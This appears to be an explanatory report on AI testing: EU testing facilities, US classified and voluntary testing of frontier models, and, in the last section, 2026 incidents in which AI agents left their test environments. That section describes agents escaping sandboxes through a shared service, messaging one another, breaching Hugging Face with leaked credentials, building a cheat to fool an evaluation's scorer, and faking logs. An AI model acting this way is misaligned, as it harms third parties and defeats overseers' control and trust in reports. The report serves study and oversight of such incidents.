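The example does not include metrics, but the obvious ones are the share of weeds the robot removes and the share of bean plants it damages. The table gives invented results for the first metric.

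| Share of weeds removed | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sun | 96% | 94% | 90% |
| Shade | 91% | 82% | 63% |

High density lowers the robot's performance by 6 points in the sun but by 28 points in the shade. As in the Stormbreaker example, testers who changed one condition at a time would have missed this interaction and expected about 85% in the worst row, not 63%.

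However, with only one row per combination, the testers cannot be sure that shade is the cause. The soil under the trees may be wetter, or the weeds there may have grown larger. The testers could check by putting shade netting over the sunny rows and repeating the trial.

Six short rows are also too few to rule out rare damage. If the bean plants stand 10 centimetres apart, there are about 600 of them. If damage to each plant is independent, a robot with a true damage rate of $q$ has a $(1-q)^{600}$ chance of damaging none. This chance falls to 5% only when $q$ reaches about 0.5%, so a trial with no damaged plants would still be compatible with a robot that would damage 500 plants in a field of 100,000.

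At the end, the company receives a report that it can show to customers, partners and investors.

### Faults that a physical trial can reveal

The company could have tested its weed detector on photographs with artificial shadows added, perhaps using Dioptra. But this would test only the detector, and the robot could still fail even if it recognised every weed.

For example, a weeding robot that moves at 0.5 metres per second travels 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. If its computer overheats in the sun and responds a tenth of a second late, the hoe may miss the weed and hit the bean plant next to it, even though a test on photographs would count the weed as correctly identified.

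The same goes for safety around people. The distance the robot needs to stop is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the delay before it brakes and $a$ its deceleration. At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.4 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, it stops in 1.35 metres. On wet soil that halves the deceleration, it needs 2.1 metres. If the designers allowed 1.5 metres, the robot could hit a farm worker whom its camera had spotted in time. A good simulation could also reveal this, but only if its makers had thought of wet soil and knew how much the wheels would slip.

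In hospitals, electrical noise from one machine can disturb the sensors of another and feed bad data to an AI model. The research centre Multitel can test for this in a shielded chamber, according to TEF-Health's *Belgian Node Brochure* (2026). The chamber's capacity is 1.5 cubic metres, so it could hold a bedside monitor but not a large scanner. Other Belgian partners test reliability, cybersecurity and bias, and a network of five hospitals supports clinical investigations.

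According to *TEF* (Barbieri, 2025), AI-MATTERS lets companies test on live production lines. These tests could show how well a robot works when parts are worn, lenses are dirty or workers behave unexpectedly. But testers have less freedom to provoke failures on a working line, because a serious failure could stop production or injure someone.

Some services involve no physical trial. TEF-Health's Swedish node validates medical models on data in a secure virtual environment managed by the Karolinska Institute and gives the developer a report. This may be enough for a model that only analyses scans, if the data include images from several hospitals.

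### Who may apply and what it costs

The facilities must be open on equal terms to technology providers in every EU country and in countries associated with the Digital Europe Programme, which provides the EU's share of the funding. This rule appears in TEF-Health's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, which reprints the Commission's guidance from the time of the funding call and adds the network's answers to applicants.

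The rules are less clear for companies from outside the EU and associated countries. According to the Commission's guidance, they can benefit if they pose no security risk, get no access to confidential information and do not endanger intellectual property. TEF-Health's own answers mention only applicants from the EU and associated countries. Other companies should therefore ask the node before planning a trial.

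Each node has a price list, and large companies pay the full price. Small and medium-sized companies, which under the EU definition have fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets, pay much less or nothing. The discount is a subsidy, and EU law restricts subsidies because they can distort competition. The facilities rely on two exceptions. The General Block Exemption Regulation lets governments give certain kinds of aid without seeking the Commission's approval each time, and the de minimis rules allow aid up to a low ceiling.

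If the list price of the robot trial is €20,000 and the company pays €4,000, it has received €16,000 in aid, and the node gives it a certificate for this amount. If the discount falls under the de-minimis rules, it uses up part of the company's allowance, so the company must keep track of any other such aid. In Austria, agrifoodTEF asks applicants for a declaration about de-minimis aid before giving them a discount.

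Nodes set their prices by country, so the same test may cost more in one than in another. The Commission expected users to pay their own travel costs, which could matter more to a small robotics company than the price of a heavily discounted test. It also required every node to offer remote access, but remote access only helps with testing software.

TEF-Health promises that applicants keep the intellectual property they bring and whatever they create during testing, and each contract has a clause on this. Applicants keep control of the datasets they provide, and the network does not pass them on without consent. The applicant signs the contract with the institution that will carry out the test. When the work is finished, both fill in an evaluation form.

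This is vetted access, in the terms used earlier. The vetting mainly concerns whether the product is ready, where the company is based and how much aid it may receive.

### Regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act

These facilities are different from the regulatory sandboxes in Article 57 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement, not an isolated computing environment like the sandboxes in Inspect. A company agrees on a plan with a public authority, then develops and tests its product under the authority's supervision for a limited time before putting it on the market. The authority also advises the company on what the law requires. If the company follows the plan and the advice in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaking the AI Act during that time.

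The weeding-robot company would use agrifoodTEF to find out how often the robot damages beans, and a regulatory sandbox to find out whether the robot's person detector is legally high-risk and, if so, what evidence the company must provide. Only the sandbox involves a regulator, but a company could use both, since the testing facilities can provide the sites and equipment for tests that an authority supervises.

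The AI Act originally required every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox running by August 2, 2026. The European Parliament's research service, cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), found that only Spain had a working sandbox in August 2025 and that sixteen countries had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox had hosted 12 high-risk systems.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July 2026, moved the deadline to August 2, 2027. It also allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to open an EU-wide sandbox for the systems it supervises. These include products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions. Small companies will get priority.

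The amending law also makes it easier to test products outside a sandbox. Companies can now test high-risk AI in medical devices under real-world conditions before they sell it, subject to safeguards and a test plan. For some other products, such as cars, each country can decide whether to allow such tests. This could bring the facilities more work, because a company with permission for a trial still needs somewhere to run it, such as a hospital or a road.

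### Use so far

By August 2026, TEF-Health had contracts for 158 services with 100 organisations, according to the running totals on its *Impact* page. Of the 98 organisations whose size it had recorded, 95% were small or medium-sized companies. Only 23 of the services crossed a national border, a modest share for a network meant to open Europe's test sites to companies from other countries.

These numbers are low for a project with a €60 million budget. TEF-Health lists 346 services in its public catalogue, so at least 188 had no contract. Dividing the whole budget by 158 gives about €380,000 per service. This overstates the cost, because the project had more than a year left and the money also pays for equipment and data systems that later customers can use.

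TEF-Health also reports an average gain of 0.9 technology readiness levels per service, or almost one step closer to market. On the page where it reports this figure, it does not explain who judges the levels, and some products would have advanced without the test.

The Flemish Government's *Application Form* (2022), a copy of agrifoodTEF's funding application, gives only targets: more than 150 clients, 1,000 services and 50 products ready for market. The project also planned to set up one regulatory sandbox.

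The Commission reviews each project after every reporting period and may audit it at the end. A separate project, CoordinaTEF, will collect performance figures from the facilities and assess their impact, according to Trust-IT, one of the companies involved. An outside evaluation would be more useful if it counted the serious faults that the trials found and checked whether the companies fixed them. Numbers of contracts and TRL gains do not measure this. For example, if a trial uncovered a dangerous fault and the company withdrew its product, the safety test would have worked, but the TRL gain would be zero.

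### Product development or safety testing?

This way of counting success supports the criticism that the facilities serve product development more than independent safety testing. The customer decides whether to test, helps choose the conditions and receives the report. Slides from a meeting of the European animal-science federation (EAAP, 2024) describe agrifoodTEF's work as a commercial relationship in which the customer directs the project. *TEF Health*, from Berlin's health-industry network HealthCapital, describes TEF-Health's goal as faster certification, regulatory compliance and market access.

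The operators respond that the two aims go together. The European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, an article promoting the programme, argues that companies can use the facilities to assess robustness, reliability and safety before their products reach the public. agrifoodTEF calls its reports independent, and several of the testers are public institutions or established testing bodies with a reputation to protect. The Commission also never intended the facilities to replace certification bodies, which decide whether certain products meet legal requirements.

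This is a reasonable defence of the programme, since a company that finds a fault early can fix it cheaply. But it does not make the reports a good guide for the public. Even if the testers measure everything correctly, the results may make a system look better than it is if the customer chose dry soil and full sun for the test. As far as agrifoodTEF's description of the service shows, a customer can also keep a bad report private.

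The EU facilities tailor each test to the customer, whereas Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme for cars, puts cars through the same set of tests and publishes the ratings so buyers can compare them. The comparison to Euro NCAP in FIWARE's *Europe launches massive AI test facilities*, a press release from the launch, is therefore misleading. A buyer who sees a report from one of the facilities should ask who chose the conditions, what the testers left out and whether the company had earlier trials.

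The EU may eventually have AI testing facilities that serve regulators. In 2024, the European Commission invited proposals for its *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*. Under EU product law, Union testing facilities work for market surveillance authorities, not for the companies whose products they test.

### After 2027

The first five years of funding end in December 2027. The Commission guaranteed free services only for the life of the funded projects. Inria, a French research institute in agrifoodTEF, limits its special prices for small companies to 2023–2027. Applicants for the original grants had to submit a plan for continuing without EU money. They may make a profit afterwards, but the Commission wants them to reinvest it in the facilities.

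TEF-Health plans to keep operating from 2028 and to publish standards for AI in medical devices. The European Commission's (2025) Digital Europe work programme for 2025–2027 also includes upgrades to existing test facilities so that they can test generative AI. The upgrades show continued interest, but they do not fund discounts for small companies after 2027.

Without new subsidies, the company in the example would pay €20,000 for its robot trial instead of €4,000. Most of TEF-Health's customers are small companies, so many could drop out or choose shorter trials under fewer conditions. The facilities would also depend more on fees from the companies whose products they test, which would make it harder for them to insist on tests in wet soil and shade.

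## Classified testing of frontier models in the United States

In a classified test, only people with a security clearance may see the questions, the marking scheme and the detailed results, so outside researchers learn only what officials release. US agencies have planned or run such tests to find out whether frontier models could help someone build a nuclear weapon or break into well-defended computers.

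### Clearances, approved rooms and Restricted Data

To see a classified test, a user needs both a clearance and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires this particular information. A chemist with a high clearance, for example, has no automatic right to read a test about hacking.

Classified testing takes place in government-approved rooms, on networks kept apart from the public internet. Officials call the most highly classified networks "high-side" systems, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. Cyber Command shares a commander with the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect the government's secret systems. They have formed a task force to work out how to run commercial models safely on high-side networks.

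That task force focuses on using AI, but testers face the same practical problem. A commercial model normally runs on its developer's servers, where nobody may send classified questions. Either the developer has to install a copy on an approved network, or the testers have to use only unclassified questions.

Sharing the results is also difficult. If a question is classified, the model's reply and the log may be too, so staff have to review them before release. A developer whose engineers have no security clearances may learn that its model failed but not which question it failed on.

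The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 places information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons in a separate legal category, Restricted Data, from the moment it exists, unless the government declassifies it. The category also covers the production of nuclear material and some of its uses in energy. Most other US secrets are classified because an official decided that releasing them would harm national security. A clearance for those secrets does not automatically give access to Restricted Data.

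A model trained only on public text might combine scattered facts into a correct detail about a nuclear weapon. On a strict reading of the Atomic Energy Act, its answer would be Restricted Data even if no secret had leaked. The courts have never settled whether the government can apply the Act this way to people who work out such facts themselves, let alone to a model.

### Why a nuclear answer key is secret

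Suppose testers want to know whether a model can give the correct value for some quantity in a weapon's design. Public books and websites give four different values, and readers cannot tell which is correct. The question may be harmless, but the marking scheme has to include the correct value, so anyone who read it would know which of the four was right.

Publishing a test's questions and exact scores can reveal the answers, even if the marking scheme is secret. Suppose a public test has $n$ yes-or-no questions and a leaderboard that anyone may enter. An outsider submits a program that answers "yes" every time, then another that changes only the answer to question 1. The score rises if the correct answer to question 1 is "no" and falls if it is "yes". Repeating this for each question recovers the whole key in at most $n+1$ submissions, or 101 for a test of 100 questions.

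Less detailed results leak less. A score on $n$ questions has $n+1$ possible values, so $k$ published scores can reveal at most

$$k\,\log_2(n+1)$$

bits of information. For one score on 100 questions this is about 6.7 bits, while the full key contains 100. A verdict of "pass" or "fail" reveals at most one bit. An agency can therefore say that a model is dangerous with much less risk than if it published the score for every question.

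Feedback to developers can also reveal classified information. Telling a company that its model answered a question correctly would confirm the answer. The testers could instead say that the model is too helpful on a broad topic, and the company could train it to refuse requests on that topic. But the company would have to guess which parts of the topic are dangerous, so it might block harmless questions too.

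Testers can check whether a model refuses an obvious request for weapon instructions, or whether it can solve problems from a physics textbook, without using classified information. These tests measure the model's willingness to help and its general ability. They do not show whether its answers about weapons are correct, which matters because a confident but wrong answer could waste a weapon builder's time instead of saving it.

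### The nuclear agency and the TRAINS Taskforce

President Biden ordered both kinds of test for nuclear risks from AI in the October 2024 *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He assigned them to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear arsenal. Within 120 days, the NNSA was to "seek to develop" a way to test quickly and systematically whether AI models create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks.

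The memorandum called for infrastructure that could run classified and unclassified tests, using Restricted Data and secret information about threats where needed. It also required regularly updated automated tests and an interface for human red teaming. The NNSA was to prepare the technical and legal means to move models, including companies' proprietary models, into its facilities quickly and securely.

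Moving a model raises legal as well as technical problems because its weights are so valuable. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong predicted that at least one agency would quietly keep a copy for its own use. This was a guess, but a developer would want a contract that forbids it. The 120-day deadline passed in February 2025, a month after President Trump took office, and it is unclear whether the NNSA had finished all its work by then.

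In November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. CAISI knows how to evaluate AI models, while the other members know about weapons, disease or hacking. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members included:

- the Department of Defense, with its AI office and the NSA
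- the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, with its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

The taskforce's members share expertise and equipment, develop new tests and carry out joint red teaming. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

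### CAISI's agreements with five developers

No general law requires developers to give CAISI models to test, so it relies on voluntary agreements. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, the two older agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks.

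The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release and support testing in classified environments. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers frequently provide models that have reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies can join the evaluations and give feedback through TRAINS.

With these versions, testers can find out how much depends on the safeguards. Suppose the public version of a model answers 5 of 100 hazardous questions and refuses the other 95. Testers cannot tell whether it could have answered 10 of them or 90. If a version without safeguards answers 80 correctly, the safeguards are holding back a great deal, and a theft of the weights or a new way around the filters would be serious. If it answers only 8, the safeguards matter much less. (These numbers are invented.)

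By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. This total doesn't show how many evaluations used classified material, how many found a serious problem or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

Some evidence suggests that CAISI has had little influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) compared the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published about their latest models. The documents listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found but none that CAISI had found. However, CAISI may have found weaknesses that it could report only in secret, or that the developers chose not to mention.

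Limited funding also constrains CAISI. Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, which was $10 million from Congress plus half of a two-year loan. It reported that UK AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law. This would make it harder for a president to sideline CAISI, but it would not force developers to act on CAISI's findings.

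### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Section 3 of President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the NSA a leading role. Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They had 60 days, until August 1, and had to consult other officials, including the director of NIST.

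The same agencies must set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order does not name anyone from NIST or CAISI among those the director must consult. The process covers only hacking, so it would exclude a model that was dangerous solely because of its knowledge of nuclear weapons or biology.

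The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model they are building would be covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

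Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to selected banks and power companies on October 1. It could give the government access from September 1. The public release might come weeks after October 1, once the banks and power companies had used the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The 30 days are therefore the maximum period of government access before these partners receive the model, and do not determine when the public receives it.

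Participation is voluntary under the order, and a developer can release a model without offering it to the NSA. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray wrongly refers at one point to "the requirement that developers provide government access", but the rest of its analysis correctly describes the order as voluntary.

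The law firm Ropes & Gray argues that if most large developers take part, others may face pressure to join or reputational damage for staying out. Because the threshold is secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, and the public cannot comment on the criteria. Developers can reduce their uncertainty by asking for a determination early, but they could not fully check the judgement. The firm also warns that foreign developers may hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

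The government has also used other powers to restrict models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the administration forced Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. Transformer describes the action against Anthropic as an export control, and says CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier but its tests had little effect on the decision. A developer might reasonably conclude that declining a voluntary review is risky, but that pressure comes from other laws and from politics, and does not make the review mandatory.

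### What the NSA's programme has done

Officials finished the framework in time but did not publish it. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that it was ready and that companies would come to a meeting the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics, or when companies would start using the framework.

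The best public account of the NSA's own progress comes from its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, who spoke in late August. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* reports that the NSA was in talks with developers and wanted "access to all the models". Kosiba did not name the companies, say whether any had let the NSA use an unreleased model, or say whether the voluntary arrangement was fully running.

"Access" could mean that the NSA uses a model on the company's servers, installs it in a government environment or has it test the security of classified networks. Some of these uses would speed up the NSA's own work without measuring the model's risks, so even a signed access agreement would be weak evidence that the NSA had carried out a safety test.

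The White House also told developers in August that the programme would exclude models released with open weights. This is an odd gap if the aim is to prevent misuse. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model and nobody can recall the copies, so testing before release would be especially useful. However, CAISI can download an open-weight model after release and test it without the developer's help.

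Several people have tried to get the framework released. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on August 3 to ask for an unclassified explanation of how it limits access to models, with a classified annex if necessary. They warned that a "black-box" process could drive customers towards Chinese models. They were concerned about more than the NSA's tests, because customers had already seen from the restrictions on Anthropic that access could end suddenly.

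The non-profit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Hale (2026) reported on the suit in early September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

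By late November, no scores from the NSA's benchmark or names of covered frontier models appeared to be public. The NSA may have done a lot of testing in secret. The public record shows an order, a finished but unpublished framework and talks with developers.

### The halt to publication

As the NSA's role grew, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the new order. The Wall Street Journal reported this in June 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the Journal report as it appears in Hindustan Times, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials involved.

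CAISI continued to test models internally. Some officials thought the order had assigned work CAISI was already doing to a new group, while OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's powers. The sources also said that the White House had made CAISI take down its May announcement of the agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was "working closely together", without confirming or denying the instruction.

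CAISI still published some work after that. In July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with UK AISI. It later published guidance, and Scale AI published a benchmark made with CAISI's help.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Type |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | GLM-5.2 | Assessment of a Chinese model |
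| July | Kimi K3 | Joint assessment of a Chinese model's hacking ability |
| October 16 | Practices for incidents during training and testing | Guidance, with the NSA and CISA |
| October 28 | DualChem | Benchmark published by Scale AI |
| November 24 | Draft on measuring how much AI helps people | Guidance, open for comment |

NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much CAISI can say in public about a model. According to the assessment, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

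CAISI compares models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a lead of $\Delta$ points multiplies the odds by $10^{\Delta/400}$. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 100 points ahead should solve it about 64% of the time.

The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 complied with requests to help develop attacks on software, and it refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. But it seemed harder to hijack or trick with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. CAISI noted that people who run the model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

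Both July assessments covered Chinese models, so the June instruction may have applied only to American ones, or officials may have allowed exceptions. Open-weight models are also easier to write about, because officials have no secret version to protect and do not need the developer's consent. Americans can therefore read their government's view of a Chinese model's weaknesses, but not those of the American models they are more likely to use.

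In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. CAISI had stopped publishing model assessments, as far as the public record shows, but it still published guidance. The joint practices of October 16 cover agents that take significant actions without being instructed to, especially unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists advice on limiting an agent's access, shutting it down and reporting what happened. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), CAISI asked for comments on its November draft by February 22.

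By late November, CAISI was publishing advice on how to test models, but its last public assessment of a model appeared to date from July. The advice helps others run better tests, but a buyer or a member of Congress can't learn from it what the government found in its own tests.

### A new name, new managers and the White House accord

By October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On September 29, President Trump had signed an order telling agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that officials had 60 days to propose a federal definition of the term. The new name does not mean that the models the center tests have passed a scientific threshold.

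Since its name change, CAISI's mandate has still been to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It works with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on methods and evaluations. The mandate lists hacking, biology and chemical weapons among the risks to focus on. It also keeps CAISI as the industry's main point of contact for testing, although developers now have a second route through the NSA's programme. NIST's AITE remains separate and measures performance on unclassified data.

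The more important change was to CAISI's management. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

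In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The head of NIST was filling in as CAISI's leader at the time. CAISI's director had lost the job in April within days of starting, and his successor had resigned after a few months.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might change or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Neither prediction had been tested by November. The critics' fear is hard to check when an assessment is unpublished, because outsiders cannot compare the original findings with the version officials use.

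The White House accord of September 29 added private oversight, not government testing. Participating companies promised to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and give an independent board committee responsibility for the results. The accord is voluntary, names no government auditor, and sets no common test method. By November, the administration had not explained how it would check that companies kept their promises.

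An outside auditor could check whether a company has tested its filters and fixed the problems it found. But the auditor's staff could not compare a model's answers with Restricted Data unless they had the right clearances. The accord therefore cannot replace the NNSA's classified tests.

### A classifier for conversations about nuclear topics

In 2025, Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear topics from harmless ones. It is an example of a safeguard that working with a nuclear agency can produce without revealing the agency's secrets.

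A classifier has to detect what the user is trying to do, which does not require the correct design of a weapon. A student asking how a reactor works and a person asking for help making a weapon may both mention uranium, but the rest of the conversation will usually differ. Experts with clearances can describe the warning signs in general terms, and a developer can then write artificial conversations to test the classifier, so the test does not require secrets or real users' messages.

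False alarms are a serious problem because so few conversations are dangerous. Let $\pi$ be the share of conversations that are worrying, $d$ the share of those that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged conversations that are really worrying is

$$\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are worrying, and that the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would catch 90 worrying conversations and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. Blocking every flagged conversation would mostly stop students, doctors and engineers from getting answers. Using the alarms to choose conversations for a closer check would be better.

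A small test cannot settle whether the classifier's false-alarm rate is acceptable. If it made no mistakes on 300 harmless conversations, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, it would flag about 100,000 of every 10 million harmless conversations. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 harmless examples without a mistake, and the examples would have to resemble what people really ask.

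Outsiders also cannot infer from the classifier how much dangerous information the model contains. A developer might install one because its model gave dangerous answers in a secret test, or as a precaution even though it gave none.

### DualChem

DualChem shows in more detail what models do, but its questions are unclassified. Scale AI made it with CAISI under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract that lets a federal laboratory and an outside party do research together. They announced the partnership in February 2025. According to FedScoop, the government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale contributed its experience building tests.

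DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are realistic and could serve a good or bad purpose, whereas many older tests use plainly harmful requests. A researcher at Scale gave the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, since the same process could make a useful material or a harmful one.

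Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, chance could shift a score by about four points either way, so the gap between a typical model and the best ones is probably real.

The models also rated the questions' risk, and their ratings differed considerably from the experts'. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dual-use, it usually answered. Answering is not always a mistake, because refusing every such question would make the model useless to chemists. The researchers expected refusals to become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but they found no such pattern. This is more worrying than the high rate of answers because it suggests that the models were not weighing risk against benefit.

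DualChem's accuracy scores do not directly measure uplift, which is the help a person gets from a model beyond what they could do without it. To measure that, testers could give the same task to two groups of beginners, one with the model and one with only a search engine:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success without it})$$

If 35% of the beginners with the model succeeded and 20% of those without it did, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. A model that scores 67% on DualChem might provide less uplift than one that scores 50% if most of its extra correct answers were easy to find in a textbook, or more if they covered the steps where beginners usually get stuck. CAISI's November draft addresses how to evaluate uplift, so the two projects complement each other.

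Outside chemists cannot check whether Scale's questions are realistic or the marking is fair, because Scale withholds the questions. They do know the number of questions, the subjects and the overall results. Nobody outside the government knows that much about the NSA's benchmark.

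## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* About half affected someone outside the company. The article's writer, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, believes there were more than 80 cases, but this is a personal tally. AISI also reported an incident in its own tests.

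The incidents had different causes. A barrier failed at OpenAI. At Anthropic, a misunderstanding left test machines connected to the internet, while AISI had allowed internet access on purpose.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Both models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in OpenAI's public products.

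Each agent worked in its own container, and OpenAI's network controls were supposed to keep the agents off the internet. Agents could get extra software from a shared internal service. Flaws in this service let agents reach the internet, and agents also used the service to leave messages for one another.

Once online, the agents looked for material related to their tasks. Between July 10 and 13, they exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems and used login details that its users had accidentally made public. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the live site and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached the live site. The agents stored files in an account at another organisation, which OpenAI does not name, and broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

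Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it disclosed the attack on July 16 and had already reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, while investigating an internal alert, OpenAI found stolen login details that matched those in Hugging Face's investigation. It announced its role the following day.

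### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. The first signs came in training, before the ExploitGym runs. On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open. The agent kept trying and attacked the shared service to try to get online. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to reply.

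| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders responsible for incidents still did not understand the significance of the messages in early July |
| June 27 | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 | An outage, and signs that agents had taken control of the shared service | Took the service offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
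| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity | Stopped the evaluation and traced the link to Hugging Face |

Almost eight weeks passed between the first of these observations and the alert that led OpenAI to shut the evaluation down. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on the earlier signs. On July 5, for example, staff knew that agents had taken over part of the testbed but treated it as a software flaw to fix. Agents were back online a day after testing resumed.

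### What METR and Redwood found

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the results of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 of them took part in the attack, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

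The investigators found that the agents wanted the scoring program to accept a cheat, which differs somewhat from early reports that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task, but they spent days working out how the scorer operated and how to trick it. Some also tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fakes, so testers cannot assume that an agent's logs are genuine.

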